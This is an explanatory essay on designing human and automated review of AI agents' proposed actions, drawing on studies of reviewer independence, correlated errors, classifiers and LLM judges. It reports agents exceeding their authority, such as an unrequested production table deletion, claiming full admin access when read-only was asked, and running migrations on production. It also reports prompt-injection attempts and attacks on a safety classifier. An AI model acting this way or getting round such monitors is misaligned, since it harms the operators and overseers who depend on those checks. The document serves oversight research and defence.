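If a request reaches the second reviewer only after the first has approved it, the second reviewer can tell that it was approved, even if the approval tool hides the first reviewer's name and decision. To prevent this, the tool has to send every request to both people. In the shop's queue, the second reviewer would then read all 1,100 changes instead of the 980 that the first approved, which is 12% more work. If only 0.5% of actions were harmful, the increase would be about 6%. But the second review would no longer have to wait for the first to finish.

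Comments and half-completed checklists can also reveal the first reviewer's verdict. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second nurse check the dose directly against the original order before looking at the first nurse's check. Busy wards rarely manage this. In the children's hospital, only 1% of checks were independent. Software can enforce independence by hiding votes and comments until both people have voted.

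According to Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing the pairs of radiologists that double read screening mammograms*, second readers in Norway and at most Stockholm centres can't see the first reader's assessment, but those at most English centres can. The evidence for blinding is mixed. Blinded readers caught more cancers in the Dutch comparison, but blinding made almost no difference in England when the first reader had raised no alarm. Hiding the first verdict is so easy that even a small gain would justify it, though it probably won't restore lost effort.

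### Record both judgments before any discussion

Each reviewer should enter a decision, a level of suspicion and a reason before the tool shows either of them what the other wrote or lets them talk.

The most direct evidence for having reviewers judge separately is the rail-control experiment by McMullan and colleagues, in which pairs who checked separately were more accurate. The study's abstract doesn't include the size of the difference, so it doesn't show how much separate checking helps. Interruptions had no detectable effect. The 198 participants were also more accurate when they only had to match one thing against another than when they had to analyse and combine information. Approving the database deletion is closer to the harder kind of task, because no single item on the screen would show that the deletion is wrong.

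Recording how suspicious each person is can help even if they never speak to each other. In *It's not a tumor*, Corbett and Munneke showed 18 students X-ray images of breasts for half a second each and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 whether a tumour was present. The students worked alone and did not know that anyone would combine their answers. Averaging two students' ratings raised d′ by 13% over the average of their individual d′ values when 5% of the images contained tumours, and by 11% when half did. The averaged ratings also beat the better student in each pair.

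The formula for group d′ gives a ρ of about 0.6 for gains of 11% to 13%, close to the earlier estimate for two people looking at the same screen. The true ρ may be lower, because the gain also shrinks when two people use the rating scale differently.

Blind reviewers can't ask each other questions, which sometimes expose problems, but they can talk once each has recorded a judgment. Some evidence suggests that talking works well at that stage. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* reports a study led by the radiologist Nuala Healy, in which discussing mammograms that two readers disagreed about reduced recalls without affecting cancer detection. Talking also helped the students in the gauge experiment, who could tell each other how clear their readings were, and the Japanese proofreaders looking for surface errors.

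Talking may be more useful still when people have to act together. Yee, Wiggins and Searle, in *Higher social cue utilisation improves communication, reduces perceived workload, and improves performance*, studied 40 newly formed pairs controlling simulated trains. Pairs who made more use of social cues communicated and performed better. The experiment compared people who already differed in their use of social cues, so better communication may not have caused the better performance. Controlling trains together also requires coordination that two approvers don't need.

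For approvals, discussion seems most useful once at least one reviewer has a doubt to explain. The shop's reviewers would disagree on roughly one change in ten, so they would rarely have to talk. But if both approve the database deletion, they won't discuss it, and the one who half remembers the refunds team may not mention it. The form could include a question asking each reviewer to name any other team that might use the data, which could help that person remember.

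The log should keep each reviewer's original judgment even if they later change their mind. Otherwise the company can't tell what each reviewer noticed alone, and its estimate of φ will partly measure how persuasive the reviewers are.

### Make different actions hard for each reviewer

Two people who never influence each other will still miss the same harmful actions if they find the same ones difficult. Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes this for two reviewers from a single pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs that different teams write using different methods. Applied to approvers, it allows each reviewer to come from a different pool, so that an action has one difficulty for reviewers of type A, θ_A, and another for reviewers of type B, θ_B. If m_A and m_B are the average miss rates,

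joint miss rate = m_A × m_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the two types of reviewer tend to find the same actions hard. If actions that are hard for one type tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the pair misses fewer actions than two reviewers with independent errors would. When both reviewers come from the same pool, the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative.

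Suppose again that 90 of every 100 harmful actions are of common kinds and 10 are hard for most engineers to catch. Reviewer A, a database engineer, misses 10% of the common ones and 90% of the hard ones. Reviewer B, from the refunds team, misses 20% of the common ones but 10% of the hard ones.

| Reviewers | Common actions missed, of 90 | Hard actions missed, of 10 | Total missed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
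| A alone | 9.0 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| B alone | 18.0 | 1.0 | 19.0 |
| Two people like A | 0.9 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| A and B | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Two people like B | 3.6 | 0.1 | 3.7 |

B alone misses slightly more actions than A alone, but A and B together miss less than a third as many as two people like A. If their errors were independent, A and B would have a joint miss rate of 0.18 × 0.19 = 0.0342. The covariance of their errors is −0.0072, which lowers the joint miss rate to 0.027.

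Two people like B would miss only 3.7% of harmful actions, so most of the improvement over two database engineers comes from B having no serious blind spot, and the rest comes from the mix of strengths. A's partner needs knowledge of the hard cases far more than general skill. Even if B missed 90% of the common harmful actions, and 82% of harmful actions overall, A and B together would miss no more than two people like A.

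A company won't know these miss rates in advance, and the theory doesn't show how often real differences between people or methods produce a negative covariance. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) notes that experimental evidence on deliberately using different methods to write programs is scarce, especially for large sets of programs. The evidence is somewhat better on people who look for faults in a single program, which is closer to what approvers do.

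### Give the second reviewer different evidence

If the agent's summary is wrong or incomplete, reviewers who rely on it share the mistake. The simplest remedy is to give one reviewer the agent's request and explanation, and the other the exact command and the state of the system it will change. For the database deletion, the second reviewer could see how many rows the command matches and which programs have read the table in the past two months. The access log would list the refunds job, which the agent's code search missed.

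This evidence should come directly from the database. If the agent copies the log into its request, it may leave out the line that matters. The second reviewer should also judge the command before reading the agent's explanation, for the same reason the FBI examiners should have studied the blurred print from Madrid before seeing Mayfield's clear one.

Suppose separate evidence reduced ρ from 0.61 to 0.25 without making either reviewer less able. Then φ would fall from 0.4 to about 0.15, and out of every 100 harmful changes, the second reviewer would catch about 18 that the first missed, instead of 12.6.

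A near miss at Citigroup shows how an error can be easier to see from another position. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a reprint of a Financial Times report, describes four payments totalling $280 that a sanctions filter stopped on their way to a customer's account in Brazil. The bank cleared the payments, but they stayed stuck in its system. Its technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen, where the amount field already contained 15 zeros. The employee did not delete the zeros, and a second official checking the transaction also missed them. In April 2024 the bank credited the account with $81 trillion. Ninety minutes later, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, and the bank reversed the entry within hours.

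The first two people handled the transaction, while the third saw its effect on the balances. No money left the bank. Citigroup told Estrada (2025), in *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*, that its preventative controls would have stopped a payment of that size from going out. The bank did not confirm the amount. CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account* gives the same sequence but also takes it from the Financial Times, so the three articles provide only one independent account of what each employee did.

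The case supports checking from a different position, but less strongly than it first seems. An $81 trillion error is unusually conspicuous in a set of balances, while a payment of the right amount to the wrong supplier might not have stood out. The third employee also found the error only after the bank had posted it, which would be too late for an irreversible action. A company could give an agent's approver the same view in advance by running the action on a copy of the data and showing the resulting balances or row counts.

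Raw evidence takes longer to read, and people may not read it well. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants could inspect the web-browsing agent's log, its screenshots and the live browser, but ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes were wrong. Participants found the material long and repetitive. A second reviewer therefore needs a short set of facts that the company has chosen in advance for each kind of action, such as the access log for a deletion or the supplier's bank details for a payment.

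### Ask each reviewer a different question

One reviewer could check whether the action is what the user asked for, and the other could check what it would do. In the shop's case, the engineer asked the agent only to find out why the order page was slow. The first reviewer would compare that request with the proposed command, see that nobody had asked for a deletion, and could stop it without knowing about the refunds job. The second would ask what else reads those rows.

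The best evidence for dividing the work like this comes from railway signalling. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) analysed an experiment in which students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated signalling programs. After some exclusions, the results covered 27 students who read the code and 36 who tested what the program did. On average, those who read the code missed 42.6% of the faults and those who tested the program missed 48.3%. Everyone worked alone, so the table shows what pairs would be expected to miss if they worked separately.

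| Pair | First program | Second program | Both programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% | 30.6% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% | 18.9% |
| One of each, if errors were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% | 20.6% |

Testers missed more faults on average than checkers, but adding a tester to a checker would catch 23.7 more faults per hundred, compared with 18.2 for adding a second checker. The mixed pair would catch slightly more faults than if their errors were independent, because checkers and testers struggled with different faults. Checkers missed 70% of faults involving the labels for a train's direction over a piece of track, while testers missed 29%. For other faults, checkers missed 33% and testers 55%.

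In another example from Littlewood and colleagues, half of the faults involve train directions. The published miss rates for individual faults imply that two testers would miss about 23% of faults and a mixed pair about 19%. Littlewood and colleagues estimate 19.2% for two testers and 19.4% for a mixed pair, but they treat all faults of one type as equally hard to find, which understates how many faults two people doing the same job would miss.

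Splitting the questions too strictly can make a pair of reviewers miss more, because each may ignore whatever belongs to the other. Suppose half of harmful actions go against the user's intent, half have bad consequences, and the reviewers' errors are independent within each half. If each reviewer misses 15% in their own half and 45% in the other, each misses 30% overall, and together they miss 6.75%. But if each misses 30% in their own half and 90% in the other, together they miss 27%, which is more than the 17.4% missed by two generalists who each miss 30% and whose errors have a correlation (φ) of 0.4. Each reviewer should start with a particular question but be free and expected to object to anything.

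Lists of requirements may help with the question about intent. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of summarising an agent's work. Participants found the most errors with a summary that set out the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. The researchers also built an interface that listed requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants using it found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Each study had only twelve participants, so the interface may still improve accuracy modestly. Even so, the result suggests that a company should test a new review screen with seeded actions before trusting it.

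### Choose people who know different things

A reviewer from another team brings different knowledge even when both reviewers see the same screen. But specialists are often scarce, and they take longer to understand a request from outside their field. They may also refuse harmless actions they don't understand, so the company should track their false-block rate.

In practice, the shop would choose someone from the refunds team only if it already knew that the team used the table. The shop can also use access logs here, sending the request to whichever team's programs have recently read the data. If the logs don't identify such a team, a reviewer from outside the database team is still less likely to share all of that team's assumptions.

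The engineer who gave the agent its task is a poor choice of independent reviewer. *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b*, which covers safety checklists in radiotherapy and related fields, says that forms meant to catch errors work best when the person who did the original task takes no part in the check. An engineer who has spent an hour planning with the agent may have come to share its mistaken belief about the table.

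Some researchers have tried pairing people by their past errors instead of their jobs. In a second experiment, Corbett and Munneke had 16 students spot small differences in the size of striped patches and search for tools among other objects. They then calculated how well the students would have performed under every possible division into eight pairs, of which there are more than two million. When tools were rare, a 0.1 lower average correlation between partners' answers on one version of the patch task went with a d′ about 0.13, or 6%, higher on the tool search. Correlations from another version of the patch task made no difference when tools were rare, but they did when tools were common.

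Corbett and Munneke report correlations as strong as −0.97 between partners' similarity on one task and their accuracy on the other. These correlations are less conclusive than they look, because all two million divisions rearrange the same 16 students, and the researchers averaged the results in groups of 225 before calculating the correlation. The experiment shows that the method can work, but it provides little evidence about whether it would work for another 16 people.

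Gommers and colleagues looked for a practical rule for pairing radiologists, using almost 3.6 million mammograms from Sweden, England and Norway. They sorted radiologists by how many cancers they found and how many women they flagged, then compared random pairs with pairs whose members were similar or opposite. No rule was significantly better than random pairing. In England, random pairs found 9.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations, and pairs formed by the six rules found between 8.9 and 9.4.

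Part of the reason may be that a programme has to use all its readers, so pairing two strong ones leaves two weak ones paired elsewhere. The spread of ability may also be too small to matter. Suppose a company has two approvers who miss 25% of harmful actions and two who miss 35%, all with independent errors. Pairing approvers of equal ability gives an average joint miss rate of 9.25%, while pairing each stronger approver with a weaker one gives 8.75%.

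A radiologist's catch rate doesn't show which cancers that person misses, so two radiologists with identical rates might miss the same cancers or entirely different ones. In *Benefits of Independent Double Reading in Digital Mammography*, 16 radiologists all read the same three sets of cases, so every pairing could be compared. Gommers and colleagues note that some pairings did better than others in that study, but that it was not designed to find a rule for choosing them in advance.

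*Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading*, a later simulation by Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, did find a small advantage in pairing radiologists with similar false-alarm rates. In the simulation for England, this pairing reduced the share of healthy women flagged by at least one reader from 5.76% to 5.51%, with no significant loss of cancers found. The improvement is mostly because two readers who both raise many alarms will sometimes flag the same healthy woman, which counts as only one false alarm.

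For most companies, pairing reviewers by job is more realistic than pairing them by error record. Twelve approvers make 66 pairs, and even 220 seeded tests give only a rough estimate of φ for one pair. A manager can see without any tests that someone from refunds and someone from database engineering know different things.

### Score each person separately

Each reviewer should receive regular feedback on their own decisions, since *Redundant Automation Monitoring* found that the prospect of individual feedback restored effort. Seeded tests show which dangerous actions a reviewer caught or missed, and later checks of refused actions show which ones the reviewer was wrong to block. A reviewer should get full credit for catching an action that the other reviewer also caught, because otherwise careful work on obvious dangers would often go unrewarded.

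Reviewers scored only on catches would be encouraged to refuse everything. Because most actions are harmless, scoring the share of correct decisions would instead encourage them to approve everything. Corbett and Munneke avoided both problems in a task where only one image in twenty contained a target. Participants gained 400 points for a fully confident catch and lost 400 for a fully confident miss. They lost 75 for a fully confident false alarm and gained up to 2.5 for correctly passing an image. Over twenty images, confidently passing everything would lose about 350 points, and confidently flagging everything would lose about 1,000. A company could set its penalties in proportion to the harm it suffers from misses and false blocks.

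Reviewers should see their own scores but not their partner's, because in Cymek and Manzey's experiment on product quality, a partner's near-perfect record led people to check less.

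## Using an automated checker in place of a second person

The second reviewer could also be a program, which doesn't get tired, costs little per check and may detect different problems than a human would.

### Testers and a classifier on the same commands

Anthropic ran the largest direct comparison, in which 1,053 paid testers and auto mode judged the same dangerous commands. Auto mode is a classifier that reads each action Claude Code proposes and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

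Auto mode alone blocked 800 of the commands, and the testers alone blocked 6. The second row of the table is a calculation, and the last row counts a command as caught if either checker blocked it.

| Who checks | Dangerous commands caught, of 1,053 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One tester | 143 | 13.6% |
| Two testers with independent errors | 267 | 25.3% |
| Auto mode | 937 | 89.0% |
| One tester and auto mode | 943 | 89.6% |

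Adding auto mode to one tester catches 76 more of every hundred dangerous commands. Adding a second tester instead would catch about 12 more, even if the two testers' errors were fully independent. It would take about fifteen such testers, all erring independently, to match auto mode. When auto mode is already in use, adding a tester catches only 0.6 more per hundred.

The testers added little mainly because they caught so few dangerous commands of any kind. The overlap between their misses and auto mode's had little effect. If the errors had been independent, instead of correlated at φ = 0.09, a tester would still have raised the combined catch rate to only 90.5%. A person who caught 70% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed would have raised it to 96.7%.

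### What the experiment leaves open

Anthropic makes auto mode and commissioned the comparison, so it has an interest in the result. It recruited the testers through a research vendor, and they knew they were being evaluated. But they were busy writing code in a test environment when the dangerous command appeared, unlike a colleague who sits down to review one deletion.

Anthropic's usage figures suggest that the form of the request matters too. Users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Many of the plan rejections are probably about preference rather than danger, but people do seem to read plans before they answer.

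The planted commands were all clearly dangerous, so they should be the easiest kind for a classifier to catch. The classifier might still stop the database deletion, because auto mode also checks whether an action fits the user's request, and the engineer asked only why the order page was slow. The classifier blocked a similar mismatch inside Anthropic, when someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. If the engineer had asked the agent to clear out old rows, the deletion would fit the request, and the classifier would have no more information about the refunds job than a database engineer has.

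Anthropic also gave no false-block rate for this test, so we can't tell how much of auto mode's lead comes from better judgement and how much from a greater readiness to refuse. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* gives earlier figures, in which auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real requests inside Anthropic and missed 17% of 52 overeager actions by the agent. These rates imply a d′ of about 3.6, much higher than the 2.17 of the shop's reviewer, though 52 actions are too few for a precise estimate.

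Auto mode did much worse on a harder test, which BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises. The experiment deliberately placed things the agent was allowed to change next to similar things it was not. Auto mode blocked 27 of the 142 actions that went beyond the agent's authority (19.0%) and 22 of the 111 permitted ones (19.8%), so it barely distinguished the two (d′ was about zero). The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, so the current version may do better. Even so, a company can't assume that a classifier that catches 89% of blatant commands will catch a similar share of its own agent's mistakes.

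Evidence from real use favours auto mode but is weaker than the experimental evidence. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions as containing serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleted production data. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

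In another evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hostile text succeeded while auto mode was on. But with permission checks turned off, only 0.09% of attempts on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so there were very few successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

### When a person is still worth adding

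Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The shop's cost figures support this recommendation, even though the testers added only six catches.

Suppose the shop already uses a classifier that misses 11% of harmful actions. As before, 0.5% of actions are harmful, a harmful one costs $50,000 on average, and a human review costs $8.60, including the cost of false blocks. Adding a human reviewer covers its cost if they catch at least 3.4 more of every 100 harmful actions, or about 31% of those the classifier misses. Anthropic's testers caught 5% of them. A careful colleague who knows the refunds job might well catch more than 31%.

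The requirement is much lower for the riskiest tenth of actions, which account for 80% of the expected loss in the earlier example. Each of these actions has an expected loss of $2,000, so even someone as inattentive as the testers would save about $11.40 per review. The shop could therefore have the classifier check every action and a person also check the riskiest tenth.

A classifier is also a poor substitute for a second person in protecting against insiders. If auto mode blocks an action, the user can switch to another mode or run the command by hand, unless other controls prevent it. The EU's rule on biometric identification requires two people, so a program would not satisfy it.

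### A program as second reader of mammograms

Breast screening offers the best evidence from real work, because several trials have compared a radiologist and a program with two radiologists.

The most direct evidence comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a breast-screening study reviewed in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. One radiologist plus an AI reader found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did (95% confidence interval from no difference to 9% more). The AI alone found 2% fewer than the two radiologists (from 7% fewer to 4% more). The AI was therefore about as useful a second reader as another radiologist. ScreenTrustCAD also tested the AI as a third reader whose results the two radiologists could not see. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this did better than the usual two readers.

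In South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women without a significant change in recalls. This 13.8% increase is close to the 13% that the second radiologist added in the Dutch programme, although the two populations differ.

The largest trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

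In the final results, published in January 2026, AI-supported reading caught 80.5% of cancers and standard reading caught 73.8% (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Both correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. An approval queue with the same results would catch more harmful actions, block no more harmless ones, and take much less human time.

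The catch rates may overstate the benefit. Based on those rates, screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without, a difference of 76. But the number of cancers that appeared between screenings fell only from 93 to 82, which could easily be due to chance. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have appeared within the two years of follow-up. Finding some of them early may have helped the women, but others might never have caused harm.

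MASAI also changed two things at once, because its AI both selected which examinations needed a second radiologist and showed radiologists where to look. The trial can't show how much each change contributed, and it did not test AI as an independent reader. But it supports using a program to decide which cases get a second human.

Programs and radiologists still tend to miss the same cancers. In the Norwegian study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the newer version of one system gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 44.5% of those that appeared between screenings. Flagging nearly half of the cancers that radiologists had not detected is useful, but many healthy women also get a top score, and someone has to tell them apart from the women who have cancer.

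### Matching faces

Studies of face matching show more clearly that a program can help because it makes different mistakes than a person does. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips, Yates and colleagues gave 57 forensic examiners pairs of photographs that were hard to tell apart. The examiners rated each pair from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same person), and four algorithms scored the same pairs. The researchers then averaged one examiner's ratings with another examiner's or an algorithm's, so neither rating could influence the other.

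The measure of accuracy was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. A typical examiner working alone scored 0.93.

| Partner for one examiner | Partner's own AUC | Accuracy of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Another examiner | 0.93 | Better than one examiner |
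| Best algorithm, 2017 | 0.96 | Better than two examiners |
| Second algorithm, 2017 | 0.85 | About the same as two examiners |
| Algorithm from 2016 | 0.76 | About the same as two examiners |
| Algorithm from 2015 | 0.68 | No better than one examiner |

Converting the 2016 algorithm's AUC to d′ gives about 1.0, roughly half the examiners' 2.1. If its noise had a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 with theirs, an algorithm that weak should have added nothing. It helped about as much as a second examiner, so its errors were probably much less correlated with the examiners' than that. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* also found that neural networks have a different kind of expertise from human experts, even at similar levels of accuracy.

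The 2015 algorithm added nothing, so being different from the human examiner was not enough to make an algorithm useful. Pairing one examiner with both 2017 algorithms was no better than using only the better one, but that pairing already had a median AUC of 1.0, so the test had almost no room to show an improvement.

The photographs contain everything needed to match two faces, but an approver's hardest cases often depend on a fact outside the request. A program that sees only the request will lack that fact too.

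### Language models share errors with one another

When the checker is a language model, it may resemble the agent much more than a face-matching algorithm resembles an examiner. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

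Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Models used as judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. A checker could similarly approve an agent's mistake because it would have made the same one.

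Recent models from different companies still tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At an error rate of 8%, that correlation means that when one model is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time.

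The average error correlation between leading models and weaker models with publicly available weights was much lower, at 0.07. The paper's averages imply that one of the weaker judges would disagree with about 57% of a leading judge's errors, compared with about 40% for another leading judge. But it would also disagree with about a third of the leading judge's correct answers, compared with about 4% for another leading judge, and in an approval queue those disagreements would be false blocks.

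Buying the checker from a different company may help, but the evidence is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 model judges to check product labels, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. A company should therefore measure how much its agent's and checker's errors overlap instead of inferring it from their brands.

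Anthropic's experiment could not measure whether the classifier shares the agent's blind spots, because researchers planted the dangerous commands. To measure this, a company needs harmful actions that an agent really proposed, such as those in its incident records. Anthropic's log for its own agents includes an attempt to run migrations on a production database and the deletion of remote code branches after the agent misread an instruction.

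A small experiment on code review is closer to the refunds problem. Zietsman (2026) planted five bugs in short programs. Each bug broke an industry-specific rule that the code did not state. Four AI reviewers examined each program five times, and all four missed a violation of a medical coding rule every time. Another bug swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught it in all five runs, but the other three reviewers never did, and Claude said each time that the swapped figures were correct.

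Automated tests written from the industry rules caught all five bugs, but their author already knew where the bugs were. The experiment can't establish how common such failures are, because it used so few bugs and they were chosen to illustrate the problem. It does show that several models from different companies can lack the same fact. The refunds job would be even harder, because no model could have learned about it from published text.

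As with human reviewers, the best remedy is probably to give the checker different evidence. In an early version of one of Zietsman's experiments, the descriptions inside the programs accidentally stated the industry rules, so the reviewer could compare the code with them. After Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples, Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. For the shop, the obvious addition is the database's access log.

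### People check less carefully behind a machine

A good automated checker may also make the person checking after it less useful. *Lean back or lean in?* describes an experiment in which 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone. Others received pictures that a robot had supposedly inspected first, with its findings marked. The marks were complete for the first 240 pictures, but in the last 80 the robot missed five defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while those working after the robot found 3.3, or 22% fewer.

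The two groups examined about the same area of each picture, spent about the same time and rated their own effort similarly. The researchers suggest that students who checked after the robot looked at the defects without fully taking them in. If so, a company would have to test what its approvers catch, because recording how long they spend on a request or which logs they open wouldn't reveal the problem.

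The evidence is fairly weak. The published p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The students may also have missed the defects because unmarked ones had become so rare, rather than because they felt less responsible.

Approvers behind a classifier would also rarely see harmful actions. If 0.5% of the shop's actions are harmful and the classifier stops 89% of those, only about one in 1,800 of the actions that reach a person is harmful. Seeded tests for that person should consist mainly of harmful actions that the classifier lets through, because catching the ones it already stops adds nothing.

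A 22% loss could decide whether the person is worth the cost, because a reviewer who would otherwise catch 40% of the classifier's misses would catch about 31%, the break-even rate in the shop's example. For the riskiest actions, the shop could send each request to both the person and the classifier at once and hide the classifier's verdict, as ScreenTrustCAD did with its third reader. The person would then at least not assume that every request in the queue had already passed a check.

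Automated checkers can also become less thorough. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked short briefs, drafted by another AI, against company filings. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. A company that uses a language model as a checker should therefore specify what evidence the model must examine for each action and avoid telling it that the agent is usually right.
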